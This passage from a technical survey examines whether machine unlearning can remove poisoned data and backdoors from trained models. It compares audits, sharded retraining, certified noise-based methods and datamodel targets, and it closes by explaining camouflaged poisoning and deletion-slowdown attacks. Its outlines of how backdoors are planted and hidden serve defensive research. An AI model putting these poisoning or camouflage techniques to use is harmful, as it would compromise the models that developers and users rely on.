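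To show that this works in practice, they trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and forged the training steps that had used a particular image. For each step, they drew many random batches without that image and kept the one whose update was closest to the real one. With batches of 1,000 images, the forged weights differed from the real ones by only about 10⁻⁶. They conclude that a claim of unlearning has to be about the procedure, and that an outsider must be able to check that the developer followed it.

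*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries are usually easy to detect. Replacing whole batches produced errors in the forged steps of at least 10,000 times the normal rounding error at standard precision. Replacing a single example in a large batch produced errors ranging from about the normal level to nearly 100,000 times as much, with the largest errors for examples with a high loss. Mislabeled poison probably has a high loss early in training, so it may be harder to hide than the ordinary digits in the original test.

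An auditor still has to decide how much error to accept. Suliman and colleagues found differences of about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated a step on the same type of graphics processor, but up to 10⁻⁶ on a different type. An auditor who set the limit at 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest log. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) adds that a randomly drawn example is extremely unlikely to work as a forgery unless someone has engineered the data. This weakens the claim by Thudi and colleagues that forging invalidates definitions based on retraining. The (ε, δ) definition concerns how probable a set of weights is under honest random training, and a carefully chosen sequence of batches provides little evidence about that probability.

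Nobody can read a model's training history from its weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) verifies the unlearning procedure with zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. It includes defences against two known kinds of forging. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) uses a statistical criterion that an auditor can check on the model's outputs, instead of comparing the model with a retrained one.

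A developer worried about poison doesn't need proof of how the model was retrained, and such proof wouldn't be enough to rule out a backdoor. Two models with identical weights respond identically to a trigger, whatever their history, so a trigger test can expose a working backdoor without any log. Even if a developer proved that they retrained without the known poison, the model could still have a backdoor from examples that nobody found.

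### The measures compared

| Measure | Access needed | Cost | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger test | Model outputs and the trigger | Very low | The trigger rarely works on the inputs tested | The attack still works, if the rate is above a clean model's |
| Planted noise | Gradients, and noise recorded before training | One training run | The test found no trace of the noise | A trace remains, though it may be harmless |
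| Influence estimate | Weights, gradients and training data | Many gradient calculations | The model matches a rough prediction of retraining | The unlearning or the estimate is wrong |
| Relearning with a clean control | Permission to fine-tune both models | Short training runs | This training doesn't restore the behaviour faster than in a clean model | Some influence remains |
| TRIAGE | Weights, gradients and three sets of texts | Gradients on a few hundred texts per set | The change is concentrated on the forget texts | The method changed little, or changed other knowledge as well |
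| Small-scale rehearsal | Similar poison and the training procedure | Many small training runs | The method works on the small model | The method is a poor candidate for the large model |
| Verified procedure | A training log or cryptographic proof | High | The developer followed the stated procedure | The claim is unproven, perhaps only because of different hardware |

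## Do formal guarantees or predicted targets remove the poison?

Measurements can miss poison, so some researchers design procedures that guarantee its removal in advance. These procedures either organize training so that retraining takes less compute, or add enough noise to hide the difference between an unlearned model and a retrained one. Datamodel Matching predicts what a retrained model would output and trains the existing model to match those predictions, but it offers no guarantee.

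### Retraining one shard at a time

The best-known form of exact unlearning is SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete an example, the developer retrains only the model for its shard, since no other model trained on that example.

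With 50,000 images split into 10 shards, each model trains on 5,000 images. If all the poison lies in one shard, the developer retrains one model, which takes about 10% of the original compute, but if every shard contains poison, the developer has to retrain all ten.

Poison that enters the data at random soon reaches most of the shards. For m poisoned examples, the expected number of affected shards is

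10 × (1 − 0.9^m)

This gives 4.1 poisoned shards for five examples, 8.8 for 20 and nearly all ten for 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the developer would need about 360 shards for half of them to stay clean. According to the 2026 survey *SoK*, using more shards reduces the computation needed for each deletion but gives the developer more models to train and maintain. Each model also learns from less data, which can make it less accurate. A developer could instead put everything from one website or contributor into the same shard, although an attacker with many accounts could get around this.

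Sharding may also stop an attack that nobody has noticed. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into ten shards, each model trains on about 25 of them. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor. If the same threshold applies to each shard's model, an attacker would need more than 1,000 documents, spread evenly, to control a majority of the votes.

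### Going back to a checkpoint

SISA also divides each shard into slices that enter training one after another, and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. The developer can restart from the last checkpoint before the poison. Anyone who keeps checkpoints can do this without shards, but the compute saved depends on when the poison first appeared. If all of it arrived in the last tenth of training, the developer repeats a tenth of the run. If 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions, the first one appears on average after 0.4% of the run, and the developer has to repeat almost all of it.

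In 2025, Rezaei and colleagues proposed a cheaper use of old checkpoints, called model state arithmetic. The developer fine-tunes an earlier checkpoint on the documents to forget, treats the change in its weights as their effect, and subtracts this change from the final model:

θ_new = θ_final − α·(θ_tuned − θ_checkpoint)

Here α sets the size of the correction. CUTS, the method described earlier for developers without the training data, subtracts a similar change but measures it from the poisoned model. In the two-weight model, w₂ was 0 before the poison, so fine-tuning the old checkpoint can reproduce the whole shift to 0.9, and subtracting that shift with α = 1 returns w₂ to 0. Fine-tuning the poisoned model can raise w₂ by only another 0.1, so the developer would need to know to use α = 9 to remove the full 0.9.

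In a deep network, the poison's effect also depends on what the model learned before and after it, so the subtraction is only approximate. The method also needs a checkpoint that is free of the poison but recent enough to resemble the final model. Such a checkpoint may not exist if the poison was spread throughout pretraining.

### How noise produces a guarantee

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proof that it satisfies the (ε, δ) definition. In the simplest case, the developer can prove that the updated parameters lie within a distance Δ of the retrained model's parameters, and then adds Gaussian noise to every parameter. If the noise is large compared with Δ, nobody can reliably tell which of the two models it was added to. A standard result from differential privacy says that, for ε up to 1, a standard deviation of

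σ = Δ·√(2·ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

is enough. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8Δ. This seems modest, but it applies to each parameter separately. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the total length of the noise vector would be around 16,000 times the distance it has to hide. The guarantee is therefore practical only if the update already comes extremely close to the retrained model.

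For some convex models, training shrinks the gap between two copies that start from different parameters and train on the same data. With a loss of ½w² and a step size of 0.1, the gap shrinks by 10% at each step. After 50 steps, only about 0.5% of it is left, and a little noise can hide that. A deep network can have directions in which the gap doesn't shrink at all, like w₂ in the two-weight model, so only noise could hide the difference there.

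Methods for deep networks therefore limit the gap by clipping each gradient to a maximum length, so that no example can move the model by more than a known amount. Some also project the parameters after each step, moving them back to the nearest point of a fixed ball if they have left it. *SoK* explains that enough training steps on the retain set, with suitable clipping and noise, can make the unlearned and retrained distributions provably close.

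Many of these proofs also assume that the loss is smooth or that its Hessian is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction). *SoK* warns that modern activation functions and losses may violate both assumptions. The common ReLU activation, for example, has a kink at zero. Newer proofs avoid the smoothness assumption, but noise and clipping still have drawbacks. Georgiev and colleagues observe that provable methods for large networks tend to reduce accuracy significantly or require major changes to training. This may be why such methods are rare. Of the 132 unlearning papers that *SoK* sorts by type, 11 offer a certificate for non-convex models.

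Training with differential privacy from the start also gives an unlearning guarantee, and the developer doesn't have to update the model. But the guarantee weakens quickly for groups. If ε is 0.1 for one example, it is 25 for a group of 250. The probability of an outcome could then change by a factor of up to e²⁵, or about 70 billion, when the group is removed, and that limit is too loose to rule out a backdoor.

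*SoK* adds a guarantee against relearning. It limits how much forgotten knowledge small changes to the weights could bring back, and carries this limit over from one retrained model to models produced by certified unlearning. The transfer holds with a probability of at least

e^(−ε) · (q − δ)

where q is the chance that another retrained model lies within a chosen distance of the first. Even if q is 95%, this gives only 35% for ε = 1 and 0.6% for ε = 5. In deep networks q may be close to zero, because training runs with different random seeds can end far apart.

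### A certified method tested on a backdoor

Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *Fully Decentralized Certified Unlearning*, tested a certified method on poisoned data split evenly among ten participants, with no central computer holding it. The participants passed the model around at random, and each trained it briefly on their own images when they received it. One participant's data included 1,000 images with a small patch in the corner and a false label.

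To remove the backdoor, the participants keep passing the model around. With a probability of 10% at each move, it goes to the participant with the poison, who takes a gradient ascent step on the poisoned images, adds Gaussian noise, and projects the result onto a ball around the original parameters. The others continue ordinary training without noise. Lamri and Maniatakos argue that only the steps taken by the poisoned participant depend on the forget set, so only those steps need noise. The noise they require is proportional to

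(L/ε) · √(p·T·ln(1/δ)·ln(N)/N)

where L is the maximum gradient length, p the chance of a visit to the poisoned participant, T the number of moves and N the number of participants. The number of poisoned examples doesn't appear in the formula, which is an advantage over differential privacy. The factor ln(N)/N reflects the fact that each participant sees only some of the messages. In return, the guarantee covers only what another participant can see, and someone who intercepted every message could learn more.

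With ε = 1, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10% on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST (images of handwritten digits), matching the rate for a retrained model. Accuracy on clean images was close to the retrained model's. Fine-tuning on the clean data left success rates of about 18% on MNIST and 25–30% on CIFAR-10, and training with differential privacy left higher rates.

Other results in the same paper weaken the case for the certified method. In a comparison over three random seeds, without noise or projection, plain fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10 to 10.9%, and the new method reduced it to 11.2%. Ordinary training therefore removed the backdoor easily, at least in those runs. Unlearning also took 100 moves, as many as the original training, so it is unclear whether it saved any time over retraining from scratch.

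The results for different values of ε raise doubts about the guarantee itself:

| ε | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60.6% | 38.2% |
| 0.5 | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 10.2% | 11.6% |
| 10 | 10.2% | 10.8% |

The strictest setting left the most poison, although a smaller ε should mean a closer match to a model that never saw the poison. With ε = 0.1, any outcome should be at most about 10.5% more likely than it would be for that model, apart from the tiny allowance δ. A model that had never trained on the trigger would be very unlikely to give the attacker's label to 60.6% of triggered digits while classifying 99% of ordinary digits correctly. Each figure comes from a single run, but even one such run would be very surprising if the guarantee held.

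One possible explanation is that the proof's assumptions failed. Lamri and Maniatakos chose L, the limit on the gradients, by grid search, but the proof holds only if L is a true upper limit, which the developer has to prove or enforce by clipping. The starting model had also been trained on the poison, and their privacy calculation counts only the later visits to the poisoned participant. It is unclear how noise on those visits could hide a difference that was already there.

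The size of the ball creates a similar conflict. A small ball improves the theoretical bounds on the loss but keeps the model close to its poisoned state. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded 60.6% of the time with a radius of 5, compared with 12.0% with a radius of 50.

### Certifying that a prediction would not change

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead certify that a given prediction would stay the same if any set of up to n training examples had been missing or altered. They say their method is neither exact nor approximate unlearning, since it doesn't change the model.

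The method, AGT, tracks a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training. For example, a single weight might start at 0, with a step size of 0.1 and a batch of four examples whose gradients are −1, −1, −1 and 1. The average gradient is −0.5, so the weight moves to 0.05. If one example could be missing, the average could be anywhere from −1 to −0.33, and the weight could end up between 0.033 and 0.1. AGT carries this interval into the next step, where the gradients are also uncertain because they depend on the weight. After training, AGT calculates the range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change to the data could have altered the prediction.

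The certificate assumes that the order of the data, the starting parameters and the training settings stay the same. The intervals widen quickly because the calculation allows every parameter to take its worst value at once, even though no single change to the data would cause this. On a toy problem with 128 points and 10 parameters, the intervals took 2 seconds to compute and had a total width of 340. An exact method reduced the width to 15 but took 54 minutes, and would be far too slow for a large network.

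Useful certificates for larger models are therefore limited to favourable cases. Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a retina-scan classifier, using batches of 6,000 images. They could guarantee that fine-tuning would not make the model less accurate unless an attacker mislabeled about 600 images per batch. On handwritten digits, they compared AGT with an ensemble of 3,000 models trained on separate parts of the data, much like SISA's shards. The ensemble took about 20 hours and AGT a few seconds, but the ensemble consistently gave stronger guarantees.

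Sosnin and colleagues suggest that a company could keep a model online after deletion requests as long as its predictions have such certificates. For poisoning, a certificate is more useful for ruling out a cause. If it shows that a suspicious prediction would stay the same after the removal of any group of up to 50 training examples, then no such group is responsible for the prediction. Developers can use a certificate without identifying the poison, but it doesn't remove the poison from the model.

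### Predicting what a retrained model would say

Georgiev and colleagues designed Datamodel Matching to supply the targets that gradient ascent lacks. It relies on a datamodel, which predicts how a model's output on a particular input depends on its training data. The linear version gives each training example i a coefficient βᵢ(x), its estimated effect on the output for input x:

predicted output for x = β₀ + sum of βᵢ(x) over the examples used in training

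To find the coefficients, the developer trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on x and fits the formula by regression, with a penalty that favours small coefficients. The predicted output without the forget set S is then

h(x) = f_x(θ) − sum of βᵢ(x) over the examples in S

where f_x(θ) is the current model's output. For example, suppose 750 poisoned frog pictures have raised the margin for "frog" on a photograph of a truck to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95%. If their coefficients average 0.006, they add up to 4.5. The predicted margin without them is −1.5, a probability of 18%.

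The developer then fine-tunes the model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set, minimizing the squared difference between f_x(θ) and h(x). Each example has its own target, so training longer rarely pushes the output past it. Georgiev and colleagues tested this method on CIFAR-10 and a 17-class subset of ImageNet. Its KLoM scores, which measure the distance from retrained models, were much better than those of earlier methods and approached those of full retraining. Fine-tuning on a retrained model's actual outputs took under 5% of the compute for full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to match that result on the forget set.

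These figures exclude the compute used to estimate the datamodels, for which the team trained between 1,000 and 40,000 models. If each model took as much compute as a full training run and each deletion saved 95% of one, the method would start to save compute only after more than 1,000 separate deletion requests. A faster estimator, TRAK, used a thousandth of the compute and gave worse scores, though still better than earlier methods. But Georgiev and colleagues say that even the most efficient attribution methods require at least about as much compute as training the original model. A developer who needs to remove poison only once could retrain with about the same compute.

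The main experiments used clean forget sets, so they don't show how well the method removes poison. One result suggests that poison would be harder to handle than randomly chosen examples. The effect of each example on itself was enough to predict the retrained outputs for random forget sets, but for sets of related examples, the datamodel also had to include the examples' effects on one another. Poisoned examples are usually related, because the attacker designs them to work together.

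A linear datamodel may also miss a backdoor altogether, for the same reason that U-LiRA can. If each random subset contains half the data, every subset may include enough triggered images for its model to learn the backdoor. Adding or removing a few triggered images would then make no difference, so the regression would give them coefficients near zero and predict that deleting all of them would change nothing. Much smaller subsets might avoid this, because some would contain too few triggered images to create the backdoor.

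Applying the method to language models would take further work. Georgiev and colleagues note that predicting the score of every class takes a great deal of computation when there are many classes, and in a language model each of tens of thousands of tokens is a class.

### When deletion helps the attacker

Exact and certified unlearning guarantee a result equivalent to training without the named forget set, so undiscovered poison remains. An attacker can even exploit the deletion. In a camouflaged attack, the attacker plants poison and camouflage examples whose effects cancel out. The model behaves normally until the attacker gets the camouflage deleted, perhaps under a privacy law.

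For example, in the two-weight model, suppose the attacker adds 50 poisoned examples with input (0, 1) and label 1, and 50 camouflage examples with the same input and label −1. The loss is lowest at w₂ = 0, so the trigger does nothing. When the developer deletes the camouflage and retrains from scratch, w₂ becomes 1 and the trigger works.

Di and colleagues demonstrated such an attack on image classifiers in 2022, using altered images that are hard to recognize as poison. After the developer deleted the camouflage and retrained the model, it misclassified an input the attacker had chosen. No improvement in unlearning would prevent this, because the retrained model is the one the attacker wants. A developer can reduce the risk by testing the model for backdoors as carefully after each deletion as after adding new data.

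An attacker can also make deletion slow. Some certified methods for linear models keep a running total of the possible error from their approximate updates, and retrain from scratch when the total passes a limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and an ordinary deletion adds 0.001. The developer can then process 1,000 requests before having to retrain. If the attacker's examples add 0.5 each, deleting three of them forces retraining. Marchant and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can design training data to have this effect. The guarantee remains valid, but the developer loses the time the method was meant to save.

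Sharded training has a similar weakness. An attacker who scatters 50 examples at random over ten shards and then asks for their deletion has about a 95% chance of forcing the developer to retrain all ten models.
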